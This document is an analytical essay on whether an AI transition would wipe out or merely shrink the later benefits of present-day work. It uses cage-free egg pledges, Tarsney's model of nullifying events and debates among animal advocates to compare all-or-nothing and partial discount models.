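# Does an AI transition erase the effects of earlier work or shrink them?

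## What is at stake in choosing between erasing and shrinking?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The AI transition is the period in which such systems arrive and change the world. Some people who devote their money or working lives to doing good expect that period to begin within a few years, which is a problem for any work whose benefits come slowly. A law, a campaign or a research programme that starts today may not yet have produced most of its benefits when the transition comes. Two simple models describe what happens to the remaining benefits. In the reset model, also called all-or-nothing nullification, an effect either survives whole or disappears. In the dilution model, also called partial attenuation, some fraction of the effect survives.

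Animal charities press food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, because the standard battery cage leaves a hen too little room to spread her wings. If AI transforms the economy while such a pledge stands, the company may use software for most of its office work but keep buying the same eggs from the same barns. It may instead go bankrupt, or new owners may drop the policy because every other part of the business has changed too, and then the pledge is void. The company could also survive and honour the pledge but lose most of its customers to other food. If it then sells a tenth as much, nine tenths of the pledge's effect is gone.

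Even without an AI transition, companies keep some pledges only in part. Ten international companies, including Unilever, Marriott and Kraft Heinz, had promised to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release that draws on the companies' own reports, none had confirmed by early November 2026 that it had done so in Asia. Unilever reports 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, is 7 percent, and it has said it will end its worldwide commitment. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2 percent of its US hotels complied with its pledge in 2025, but none in Greater China did.

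Campaigners also count each pledge as kept or unkept. Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reported a 92 percent fulfillment rate for pledges with deadlines up to 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier. In the United States, The Humane League (2026), a charity that campaigns for farmed animals, found that most of the food manufacturers it assessed had followed through, while some had removed their policies and others had stopped reporting. The grocery chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

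A fulfilment rate of this sort looks like the reset model, since each pledge is either fulfilled or not, while the regional percentages look like dilution. The same industry can therefore fit either model, depending on whether one counts pledges or eggs. The 92 percent is also a poor guide to how many pledges would survive an AI transition, because the pressures in these cases, mostly cost and thin supply, are far milder than those a real AI transition would bring.

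### Effects and what they are worth

An intervention is any project that people undertake to do good, such as a campaign, a law, a research programme or a grant. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For the egg campaign, that effect is smaller than the number of hens living outside cages. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that a peak in new corporate pledges does not prove that campaigners caused it, because legislation may have done so. A pledge has little counterfactual effect if the law will soon require the same change anyway. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones, and ten US states have banned the cages, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both.

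The same reasoning applies after an AI transition. Suppose buyers become so rich that nobody minds the extra cost of cage-free eggs, and every producer gives up cages. The company still keeps its pledge, but its hens would have been out of cages without it, so the pledge's counterfactual effect is now zero. Saying that the pledge "survives" can therefore be misleading, because the company may keep it after it has stopped making a difference.

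Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An even chance of sparing a million hens or none has an expected value of half a million hens spared.

With these terms the two models fit on one line each. Let A be the value that an intervention produces before the transition, and B the value it would produce afterwards if the transition took nothing away. B already allows for ordinary losses, such as pledges that companies would have dropped in any case. In the reset model the whole of B survives with probability q, the survival probability, and otherwise none of it does. In the dilution model a fraction k of B remains, the fraction kept. This gives

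reset: A + qB

dilution: A + kB

Both q and k run from 0 to 1, so neither formula can represent an effect that the transition enlarges or turns harmful. Both outcomes are possible.

The formulas have the same shape, and they give the same total if q and k are both 0.1. The choice between them still matters because estimating q and estimating k mean answering different questions. For the egg pledge, q depends on whether the company will exist, whether its managers will still feel bound by an old promise, and whether anyone will be farming hens. The value of k depends on how many eggs the company will buy. Somebody who thinks only of resets will see that the shrunken company still honours its pledge and set q close to 1, overlooking how few eggs it buys. Somebody who thinks only of dilution can make the opposite mistake and give a k of 0.5 to a law that courts will either enforce or ignore.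 That may be a fair average, but the law will never be half-enforced, so the figure can mislead a charity that has to plan for what could actually happen.

### Where a fraction might come from

For the egg pledge, k comes from sales. For interventions that work through people's say over what happens, the natural candidate for k is a share of influence, meaning the part of the total power over an outcome that one actor or group holds. A foundation that provides a tenth of the money in a field has a good deal of say in it. If AI makes others vastly richer while the foundation's funds stay the same, its share falls, and the effects that depend on that share may fall too.

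A second kind of share concerns the AI systems themselves. If their behaviour comes to affect how the world treats animals, or anyone else, then people can try to influence the future by influencing what developers feed into the systems. Training data are the texts and other material from which a language model acquires its abilities and habits. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, using a vast general collection of text, until the model predicts the next fragment well. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape how the model behaves with chosen examples, written principles and graded answers.

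*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) mentions Compassion in Machine Learning, a group that creates synthetic text for training models, to nudge them towards concern for animals. One could take k to be the group's share of all the training text, which would be tiny. But the formula A + kB doesn't determine whether a share of the text gives the same share of influence.

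### How soon, and why the date matters

Forecasts from 2026 differ by more than twenty years. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters,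 who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047.

Differences in definition do not explain much of the gap between the forecasts. If anything, the short forecast uses the stricter definition, since Lifland and colleagues mean AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Recent evidence leans towards the earlier dates. The panel answered in April and May, and its experts expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. One model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. But the short forecast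 depends heavily on a single recent estimate by the evaluation group METR, which thinks AI progress at the company Anthropic is now running at about twice its historical rate but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

A machine that can do all office work would also not transform the egg industry on its own. The panel answered a question closer to the transition itself, about how AI will rank by 2040 among the technologies of history. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI will rank level with the invention of agriculture or higher, and another 35 percent chance that it will rank one level below, with electricity.

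The date of the transition matters because it determines how an intervention's value divides between A and B. Suppose an egg pledge takes effect at the start of 2027, would last thirty years without transformative AI, and keeps a million hens out of cages at any one time. If a hen-year is one hen spending one year outside a cage, the pledge would be worth 30 million hen-years without transformative AI. The table gives the totals in millions of hen-years for an early and a late transition, with q or k at 0.1 and at 0.5.

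| Transition at the start of | A | B | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 29 | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| 2050 | 23 | 7 | 23.7 | 26.5 |

If the transition comes late, using 0.1 when the true value is 0.5 undervalues the pledge by about a tenth. If it comes early, the same error makes the pledge look worth a quarter of its true value. Rough estimates of q and k are therefore good enough for people who expect a late transition, but not for those who expect an early one.

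### Who has to choose

Donors face this choice when they decide whether to fund a campaign now or hold the money back, and charities face it when they plan. Harris points out that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make any difference. If such a campaign started in 2027 and a transition came in 2028, its A would be zero. All of its effects would be in B, so its managers need to judge how much of B to expect.

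Researchers who compare causes need to discount them consistently. They may heavily discount an egg pledge, because companies are obviously fragile, and forget to discount a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Yet a child whom that charity saves in 2027 will, with luck, live nearly all of their life after a transition in 2028. A saved life may deserve a far higher q than a corporate promise, but a researcher who thinks so should write down both numbers. Otherwise, the ranking of the causes depends on a discount applied to only one of them.

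The argument has been most explicit among animal advocates, and I think the nature of their work explains a good part of it.

Farmed animal advocates' largest recent successes are promises, which deliver their value slowly and depend on the company that made them. Hens cannot vote, buy or sue, so they cannot restore a promise that lapses. The AI transition could also remake animal farming. Harris lists more intensive factory farms, cheap cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) and extinction as possibilities. Many advocates belong to, or take funding from, the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of helping others and has followed AI forecasts closely for years. Harris spent years working full-time on farmed animals before moving towards AI safety.

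The responses Harris describes differ in how they weigh A and B. Advocates can concentrate on quick, well-tested improvements, such as more humane slaughter on shrimp farms, which maximises A and treats B as roughly nothing. Or they can look for work that pays off mainly after the transition, such as preventing a European ban on cultivated meat that could last for decades, an example Harris takes from Benjamin Hilton. Harris accepts that the first response is reasonable for people who doubt that anyone can foresee or steer what follows the transition, but is least hopeful about it. In Harris's view, it lowers the chance that factory farming will be more or less over by the time transformative AI arrives, and the long-run effects of ending factory farming matter far more than a few years of reduced suffering. That judgement holds only if a good part of B survives the transition.

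## How does the model of sudden erasure work?

The most detailed model of sudden erasure comes from the debate over longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. One objection is that nobody can tell what those effects will be. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (*Synthese*, 2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney takes up one version of this objection, that the improvements people make today do not last long enough. In his model, a difference lasts at full strength until some later event wipes it out. He uses the model to work out how rare such events must be for the distant future to outweigh the present. He did not write it with the AI transition in mind, but most of the mathematics also works over a period as short as thirty years.

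### Two states and four factors

An intervention in Tarsney's model tries to put the world into some state, S, when it would otherwise have been in the opposite state, not-S. For example, if a campaign persuades a country to ban battery cages, S is the state in which the ban is in force, and not-S is the state in which it isn't.

The campaign's value depends on four factors. Importance is how much better S is than not-S at any given time. Tractability is how much the campaign can raise the probability of S. Persistence is how long S tends to last once it begins, and complement persistence is how long not-S would have lasted without the campaign.

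Complement persistence is easy to forget. If parliament would have banned cages five years later anyway, a ban that lasts a century makes a difference for only five years.

### Events that end the difference

Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying events" for events that cut a difference short. A negative one puts the world into not-S, and a positive one puts it into S. In his main example, a grant for pandemic research might save humanity from extinction, and S is roughly the state in which an intelligent civilisation exists. A later war in which that civilisation destroys itself would be a negative event, and the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth after humanity died out would be a positive one. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on whether anyone made the grant.

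For the cage ban, a negative event might be a trade deal that forces the country to scrap its farm welfare laws. A positive event might be a ban across the whole trading bloc. Either event ends the campaign's effect, even though the positive one is very good for the hens.

Tarsney calls an event "exogenous" if its probability does not depend on which intervention somebody chooses. The word is a little misleading, since a war that a civilisation starts against itself still counts. The condition fails for a campaign so aggressive that it provokes the repeal of older welfare laws, and for a campaign that leaves behind a strong organisation able to defend the ban.

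### From a rate to a discount

Tarsney assumes that nullifying events arrive at a constant average rate, r per year. To find the chance that none has arrived after t years, divide the t years into n short steps. The chance of an event in any one step is about rt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

e^(−rt)

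where e is about 2.718. If the intervention raises the probability of S by p, and S is better than not-S by v per year, the expected benefit in year t is p × v × e^(−rt). Adding this up over all future years gives

expected value = pv/r

The average wait for the first event is 1/r years, so pv/r is the probability of success (p) times the yearly benefit (v) times the average number of years the benefit lasts (1/r).

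Suppose the campaign raises the chance of a ban by ten percentage points, and the ban would keep a million hens out of cages at any one time. Suppose also that repeal-type events occur at a rate of 0.005 a year, and events that would have brought in a ban anyway at 0.015. Together, these rates give an r of 0.02, or one event every 50 years on average. The campaign is then worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 50, or 5 million hen-years. The probability that the ban still makes a difference is 82 percent after ten years, 50 percent after 35 years, and 14 percent after a century.

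With these numbers, choosing a country that is less likely to ban cages on its own can improve the campaign more than guarding the ban against repeal. Halving the risk of repeal raises the campaign's value to 5.7 million hen-years, while running it in a country that is half as likely to ban cages on its own raises the value to 8 million.

The ten percent yearly discount that some analysts apply to animal charities has the same form, with r at about 0.1.

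A constant rate r fits repeals and elections better than an AI transition, which happens once, but we can represent the transition by raising r temporarily. If the transition adds 0.3 a year to the usual rate for five years, the chance that this added risk causes no nullifying event is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent, and every later benefit shrinks in expectation to 22 percent of what it would have been. This 22 percent is the survival probability q in the formula A + qB, so q is the chance that the transition brings no nullifying event of either kind. A transition that makes everyone so rich that cages disappear by themselves lowers q just as much as one that bankrupts the company that made a pledge.

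### How rare the events must be

Tarsney compared spending $1 million on the pandemic research with spending it on public health programmes in poor countries, which would yield 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (each equal to one year of life in full health). To find p for the research, he supposed that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everybody spent that whole time working on nothing else. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is two in a hundred trillion. He deliberately chose a figure that is almost certainly too low, to test whether the case for the long term holds under harsh assumptions.

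In Tarsney's steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and keeps producing about 6 billion quality-adjusted life years a year, 600,000 times what the health money buys. Multiplying that ratio by p gives 0.000000012, so by the formula pv/r, the research beats the health programmes only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, or one event in about 83 million years. He thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might exceed that threshold by itself.

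In his cubic growth model, humanity settles other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around an average star. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, and the sum of t³ × e^(−rt) over all future years is 6/r⁴, so cutting r to a tenth multiplies the value by ten thousand over much of the range. The research is now worth more than the health programmes if r is below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. The last two columns of the table give the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

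| Rate r per year | Average wait for an event | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

These thresholds depend heavily on the harsh assumptions. If $1 million cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and a future Earth holds a hundred times as much value as today's, the research is the better option in the steady state model whenever r is below about 0.006.

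Nobody knows r, and uncertainty about it raises the expected duration of an effect. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. The effect would last ten years on average in the first case and a thousand in the second, so its expected duration is 505 years, compared with about twenty years if r were the average of the two rates, about 0.05. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the possibility that events are rare. The longer an effect has lasted, the more likely that possibility becomes, so the expected discount rate falls over time. Tarsney found that a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars, combined with a one in a thousand chance that r is then no more than 0.000001, is enough to make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes.

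He was uneasy about this result because it rests on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and many people doubt that anyone should act on those.

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry raised a different objection in a 2022 critique of a draft. Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now, and p covers everything that happens before then. Someone who doubts that effects last is unlikely to grant that they survive the first thousand years. This does only limited damage to Tarsney's own argument, since he set p so low. It is much more serious for anybody who wants to apply his numbers to the AI transition, which would probably happen within those thousand years. Neither the thresholds in the table nor a long record of survival in ordinary times provides information about q. If a law has stood for a century, elections and recessions probably rarely topple it, but it has never been through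 anything like the arrival of transformative AI.

### A smooth curve made of sudden endings

The curve e^(−rt) declines smoothly because it averages over many possible histories, but in each history the effect disappears all at once. Suppose a thousand countries pass the same cage ban in the same year, and nullifying events strike each country separately at a rate of 0.02 per year. After 35 years, about 500 bans still make their full difference and about 500 make none, so the average effect is about half of the original.

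A food company whose purchases of cage-free eggs fall by 2 percent a year follows almost the same curve, and after 35 years it buys half as many eggs as at the start. Over all time its pledge is worth nearly as much as one of the bans, if both begin with the same number of hens. But if the ban still makes a difference in year 35, its expected future value is as high as it was on the first day, because the rate of erasure stays constant, so defending the ban is worth as much as winning it was. The company's pledge has only half its value left to defend by then.

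Many effects that each vanish suddenly can add up to a total that shrinks smoothly. An early draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) compared the discount to proton decay, which many physicists expect but have not confirmed. If protons have a half-life of about 10³⁰ years, a fraction of about 7 × 10⁻³¹ of them decays each year. Each proton decays all at once, but any visible lump of matter contains so many that it shrinks smoothly. Similarly, if a charity has a thousand pledges that fail independently, its total effect will decline gradually, even though each pledge is either making its difference or not. But an AI transition could make all the pledges fail in the same few years for the same reason, and the charity's total effect would then disappear about as suddenly as that of a single pledge.

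### A push that lasts without holding anything in place

The model doesn't cover some effects. One is a speed-up, such as bringing a useful technology forward by a year, which leaves everyone a little better off for as long as conditions keep improving. Tarsney gives a more abstract example in a footnote. Suppose the quality of a society's moral values is a position on a line, and in each period it moves one step up or down with equal probability (an unbiased random walk). If an intervention moves the society from +2 to +3, its expected position is one step higher at every later time.

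Yet the push has not put the society into any lasting state. A hundred periods later, the society will typically have wandered about ten steps from where it started, and it may well be far below zero. Nobody could detect the push by looking at the society then. The gain exists only in comparison with the same society without the push, and no event ever cancels it.

Small changes to the rules of the walk can greatly change how the push's effect lasts. Suppose the society has a natural resting point, and each period moves it, on average, a tenth of the way back there. The expected gain from the push is then 0.9 of a step after one period, 0.81 after two, and less than half a step after seven. This is dilution, in which the remaining fraction of the gain shrinks over time.

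Suppose instead that the line has no resting point but has two ends, at 0 and 10, and that a society that reaches either end stays there. In a fair walk, the chance of reaching 10 before 0 is the starting position divided by ten, so the push from 2 to 3 raises the chance of ending at the top from 20 to 30 percent. In seven histories out of ten, the society ends at the bottom despite the push, and in two it would have reached the top anyway. In the remaining one, the push makes a permanent difference of ten steps. The expected gain is still one step, as in Tarsney's footnote.

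Whether the effect of earlier work lasts, fades or becomes unpredictable depends on the underlying dynamics of society, which the people doing the work may have no way of knowing.

### Attractor states

The trapping ends of the line are a simple case of what the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, called attractor states. An attractor state is a set of detailed conditions the world could be in at one moment, where the world tends to stay within the set for an extremely long time once it enters.

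In their account, an effect that does not wash out requires at least two attractor states, one of them much better than another. The world must not yet be in any of them, but must have a fair chance of settling into one in the foreseeable future. Somebody must also be able to change the odds.

Human extinction is their clearest example, since humans would be very unlikely to evolve again. Another is a world government. States often change their institutions because they lose wars or their people revolt, but a world government would have no rivals, and surveillance and AI-controlled police could make revolt very difficult. A later version of the paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), uses the name "persistent states" instead and puts more weight on AI. Its examples include an authoritarian leader who gains world power through superintelligent AI and hands control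 to a system with the same goals. Entering a persistent state would be a lock-in.

Tarsney defines an attractor state as one with a very low rate of negative events. His 2020 draft named two ways the recipe could fail. One is "weak attractors", the worry that the states people aim for, such as just institutions or concern for a wider circle of beings, may be too easy to leave. People could then make these states more likely a hundred years from now without making them any more likely a million years from now. His two models address this worry.

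The "neutral attractors" worry is that the states that do last have no reliable value. A civilisation spread over many stars might be almost indestructible and still drift between kindness and cruelty. Helping it to exist would then have a lasting effect, but one with an expected value close to zero. Tarsney left this problem for others, though in the published paper he gave a reason to doubt that the expected value would be so low. The good and bad possibilities would have to cancel almost exactly, which would be an odd coincidence.

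Tarsney seems to disagree with Greaves and MacAskill about institutions. Tarsney expects a higher r for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because others can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails. Greaves and MacAskill think that some institutions could last indefinitely. I think both can be right, because Greaves and MacAskill are writing about institutions that would control technology nobody has yet used in this way, and most of today's reforms have no such protection. A cage ban passed in 2027 would be easy to undo. If the world later settled into an attractor state, the ban would matter after that mostly through any effect it had on the odds of reaching that state rather than another.

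### Which interventions have only two states

Preventing extinction comes closest to a real case of two states, since a civilisation either exists or does not. A child whom a charity saves from malaria is also either alive or dead. Most other work doesn't fit two states as well. A law is either in force or not, but inspectors may enforce it strictly, loosely or hardly at all. The European ban on battery cages left many hens in larger cages, which campaigners would have counted as neither S nor not-S. Public concern for animals, a charity's share of the funding in its field and the market share of cultivated meat all vary by degree.

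Climate change is a hard case even for people who think in terms of attractor states. Greaves and MacAskill listed it as a possible example, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether a warmer planet would be permanently worse to live on or would mainly cause harm while people adjusted.

Tarsney knew that a single yes-or-no objective was a simplification. He pointed out that research on making AI systems pursue the right goals might raise both the chance that civilisation survives and the welfare of the people in it. He defended the simplification by arguing that one objective of a project usually matters many times more than the others, so leaving out the rest does little harm. That is a fair reason for ignoring side benefits, but it doesn't justify treating the main objective as all-or-nothing when it can be achieved to different degrees.

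The number of states matters less than what the later event does. Suppose that concern for animals runs from 0 to 10 and a campaign raises it from 4 to 5. If an upheaval then sets a new level that doesn't depend on the old one, the campaign's effect is gone, and the discount e^(−rt) applies exactly as it does with two states. If the upheaval instead halves the level, it falls to 2.5 with the campaign and 2 without it, so half of the effect remains. Likewise, an egg company's bankruptcy erases the effect of earlier work on that company, while a loss of customers only shrinks it.

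## Should effects after the transition be counted as zero?

A charity making plans needs some estimate of what its work will be worth after the transition, and the simplest estimate is zero. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Vaintrob and West, 2025) recommended zero for most of what animal advocates do now. Anima International, a charity that campaigns against cages in Poland, had asked for advice on how transformative AI should affect such work. Vaintrob and West mostly think about AI and do not work on animal welfare. They spent about three days on the review and described it as rough research notes. Several people who know the animal movement well objected in the comments, and their objections show that the reason for choosing zero matters a great deal.

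### The case for zero

Vaintrob and West divide the future into the periods before and after a "paradigm shift", when most present assumptions about the world stop holding. They expect that by about 2035 little will be as it is today, though they allow that AI progress may stall or turn out to matter less. Current efforts to help animals depend on particular firms, laws and farms. An egg campaign needs a company that fears bad publicity and a farmer who would otherwise use cages. Vaintrob and West think it is very unclear whether McDonald's would honour an egg pledge once human labour had lost its economic value. McDonald's, eggs and cages might not exist by then. If a powerful AI system seized control of the world, it would void every pledge and welfare law at once.

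They do not expect many farmed animals in a transformed world in any case. A technology nobody has thought of yet may replace laying hens, as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons.

Their other reason is that uncertainty builds up so fast after the shift that a project's later effects could as easily be harmful as good. This is their answer to people who say that the future may hold so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them outweighs a certain gain now. They argue that an equal chance of harming those animals would cancel out the tiny chance of helping them.

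For these two reasons, their rule is that advocates should count only the effects before the shift, unless they have a specific and compelling account of why a result will outlast it. Somebody who thinks McDonald's will keep its pledge for ten years should count the hens affected during those ten years.

Vaintrob and West allow some exceptions to the rule. They think parts of US law are unusually likely to survive the transition. For example, the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy "surplus" farm products, and such laws, perhaps enforced by AI systems, could keep factory farms running after everyone had stopped wanting the meat. They compare this to American dockworkers who are still paid under their contracts after machines took over their jobs. They would count the later effects of preventing such a law.

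### From 37 years to nine

The review's one worked example adjusts an earlier estimate of the cost-effectiveness of Anima International's work in Poland. That estimate weighted the benefits of company pledges by the probability that they would still be relevant in each future year, with the median pledge staying relevant for 37 years. Vaintrob and West drew a steeper probability curve to allow for AI, which reduced the median to nine years. They called their curve oversimplified and did not strongly endorse it, but they felt fairly strongly that charities should discount in some such way, even if only by ten percent a year, which leaves 35 percent of the value after ten years and 12 percent after twenty. As a cruder alternative, they suggested ignoring everything beyond year ten.

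If both curves fell at a constant yearly rate, the cut from 37 years to nine would remove about three quarters of the campaign's expected value, because a pledge would matter for 13 years on average under the replacement curve instead of 53 under the original.

Both curves are reset models. They give the probability that a pledge is still relevant, and in any one possible future the pledge counts in full until it becomes irrelevant, then counts for nothing. In a footnote, Vaintrob and West wrote that the shift may look gradual, that there may be several shifts, or that agriculture may have its own, and that a partial or gradual framework might be better than theirs. They also asked whether pockets of the world might stay fairly normal, as Amish communities have. If a tenth of a company's egg business were in such a pocket, a tenth of its pledge's effect could continue. A probability curve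 can represent that only if we read the probability as the fraction of the effect that remains.

### Six futures for one pledge

Lewis Bollard, who works on farm animal welfare at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked why effects after the transition were discounted all the way to zero. He described six kinds of world that might exist in 2050 and considered whether McDonald's cage-free pledge would still be relevant in each. Michael Dickens, another commenter, then gave rough probabilities.

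| The world by 2050 | Is the pledge still relevant, in Bollard's view? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans remain; they have become computer copies of minds, or worse | No | 65% |
| Humans remain, but food has changed completely | No | 15% |
| Radical change; people eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No | low |
| Radical change, but McDonald's survives | Yes | low |
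| Artificial general intelligence matters about as much as the internet did | Yes | about 0 |
| No artificial general intelligence | Yes | 15% |

Bollard did not think the pledge was obviously more likely to lapse than to survive. He argued that people will still want cheap, tasty and convenient food, and that McDonald's would have no clear reason to drop its egg policy even if it dismissed all its staff.

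West answered that he was claiming only that nobody should assume a pledge keeps its value by default. If McDonald's ran without workers, the world would already be very different, and the company's new management might not honour an old promise. Machines able to run a restaurant chain would also probably soon find a more profitable way to produce eggs than battery cages. The pledge would then forbid a practice nobody wanted to use, and it would offer no protection if the new method were crueller.

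Part of this disagreement is about whether or when a transition will happen, while q covers only the worlds in which one does. In two of the three worlds where Bollard expects the pledge to last, there is no transition, because AI either falls short of general intelligence or changes no more than the internet did. Those worlds are a reason to expect more of the pledge's value in A, the part that comes before any transition, but not a reason to expect a high q. The same is true of Groff's estimate that there is an over 50 percent chance that AI's impact is either more than ten years away or not so radical, and of Vasco Grilo's preference for a 3 percent yearly discount.

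Dickens's figures imply a very low q. They add up to 95 percent, leaving about 5 percent for the two worlds he marked as unlikely. A transition happens in 85 percent of his futures. If that 5 percent is split evenly between the two worlds, McDonald's and its pledge survive a transition in 2.5 percent of futures, and q is 2.5/85, or about 3 percent. Even if all 5 percent went to the world where McDonald's survives, q would be only 6 percent.

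Bollard gave no probabilities. A transition happens in four of his six worlds, and the pledge survives in one of those four, so q would be 25 percent if the six worlds were equally likely.

Counting effects after the transition as zero is a good approximation if q is 3 percent and a bad one if q is 25 percent. If we again use the Polish curves with a constant yearly rate, and assume that the steeper one counts nothing after the transition, a pledge has 13 years of relevance before the transition and could lose another 40 to it. With q at 3 percent, the pledge keeps about one of those 40 years, for a total of 14. With q at 25 percent, it keeps ten, for a total of 23, and a charity that counted them as zero would miss more than two fifths of the value.

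Dickens gives a 50 percent chance that everyone dies. If we exclude that outcome, a transition happens in 35 of the remaining 50 percentage points, and the pledge's q rises to about 7 percent. That figure is more useful to a donor comparing egg campaigns with malaria nets, since extinction would cut short the benefits of both, along with those of nearly every other charity.

### Wealth and habit

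Michael St Jules pointed out that the pledge could stop making a difference even if McDonald's survives, if automation made people rich enough to buy cage-free eggs anyway or to accept a law requiring them. Animal advocates who had invested in AI might also become rich enough to pay farms to switch. According to a comment on *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?*, if the world or donors to animal causes will be far wealthier by some date, advocates should severely discount what their current work would achieve after that date.

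This argument works only if hens are kept in cages because of money, and the American market gives some reason to doubt that. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, estimate that a dozen cage-free eggs cost 19 cents more to produce. Americans buy about 94 billion eggs a year, and slightly more than half still come from caged hens, according to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026). Producing all of those without cages would cost less than an extra $800 million a year, or a little over two dollars per American.

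The extra cost of cage-free eggs is much larger for shoppers than for producers. In Chicago, Bollard and Buckland found that Target's cheapest cage-free dozen cost $4.69, against $2.99 for caged eggs. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Richer shoppers would mind the mark-up less, so St Jules is probably right about the direction. But the United States has long been rich enough to give up cages, and wealth alone has not led it to do so.

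St Jules's other point is a reason to think the effects of earlier work could survive the transition. Dickens argued that McDonald's would probably not last a decade after transformative AI, because people a thousand years ago had nothing like it and could not have imagined it. St Jules replied that if humanity survives, most of the same people will be alive after the change, with much the same tastes and values. In his view, cultures change mostly because new generations replace old ones, which takes far longer than ten years, and much longer lifespans could slow this further.

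That is a strong reply to the medieval comparison, because a thousand years of invention in a decade would not replace the population as a thousand years would. It doesn't apply to the 65 percent of Dickens's futures that contain no physical humans. It is also a better reason to expect the Egg McMuffin to last than to expect the company's egg policy to last, since a customer who grew up with the sandwich may insist on the taste without ever having heard of the policy.

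### What high egg prices did to pledges

To support his reply, West wrote that an egg price rise of about 40 percent is already enough for companies to feel they have cover to abandon their pledges, and that upending the whole global order would give them an even better excuse.

American companies have recently had far more cover than that. The country's egg farms lost 151.2 million hens to bird flu between February 2022 and April 2026, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026). A dozen eggs cost $2.25 in April 2026, 62 percent less than a year before, so the price in April 2025 must have been about $5.90.

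Several of the largest buyers backed away from their cage-free pledges while prices were high or unstable. Walmart and Kroger announced in August 2022 that they would miss their 2025 deadlines, according to WATTAgNet's *Cage-free caveats are quickly becoming the new normal*. Walmart blamed cost and availability, and Kroger blamed slow suppliers and customers who wanted affordable eggs, according to Food Processing's *Walmart, Kroger Fall Behind on Cage-Free Egg Pledges*. Target did the same in August 2024, which The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Target won't meet its cage-free egg goal in 2025* (2024) attributed to bird flu and affordability. At the end of that year Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Food Lion and Stop & Shop, moved its deadline from 2025 to 2032. Arizona's governor also delayed a state ban on caged eggs by seven years, and Nevada's delayed one by 120 days.

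Over the same period, many more companies went cage-free. The Open Wing Alliance (2023), the coalition of campaign groups that keeps the tally, counted 1,157 by the spring of 2023, out of almost 2,500 pledges. By June 2025 the number had passed 1,400, out of more than 2,700, according to Bollard and Buckland. The coalition's fulfilment rate did not fall either. It was 89 percent for pledges with deadlines up to 2022, and Sarfas reported 92 percent for those with deadlines up to 2024.

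These rates probably overstate progress. They count companies rather than hens, and a commenter on the announcement by Betts (2025) noted that 92 percent is too high a measure of progress if the companies with the most hens in their supply chains keep fewer promises. That seems to be the case in the United States, where supermarkets sell more than half of the eggs. Vox found that Kroger, Publix and Walmart were far behind on their pledges, while Aldi, Wegmans, H-E-B and Albertsons did not publish their progress. The 92 percent also leaves out the largest group of promises, the more than 1,000 that Faunalytics counted with a 2025 deadline.

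Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of delayed and dropped pledges, but Bollard and Buckland wrote in 2025 that hundreds of companies were trying to break theirs. So by the middle of that year, companies had kept about half of all pledges and were trying to break perhaps a tenth or more. For the rest, either the deadline had not arrived or the company had not reported.

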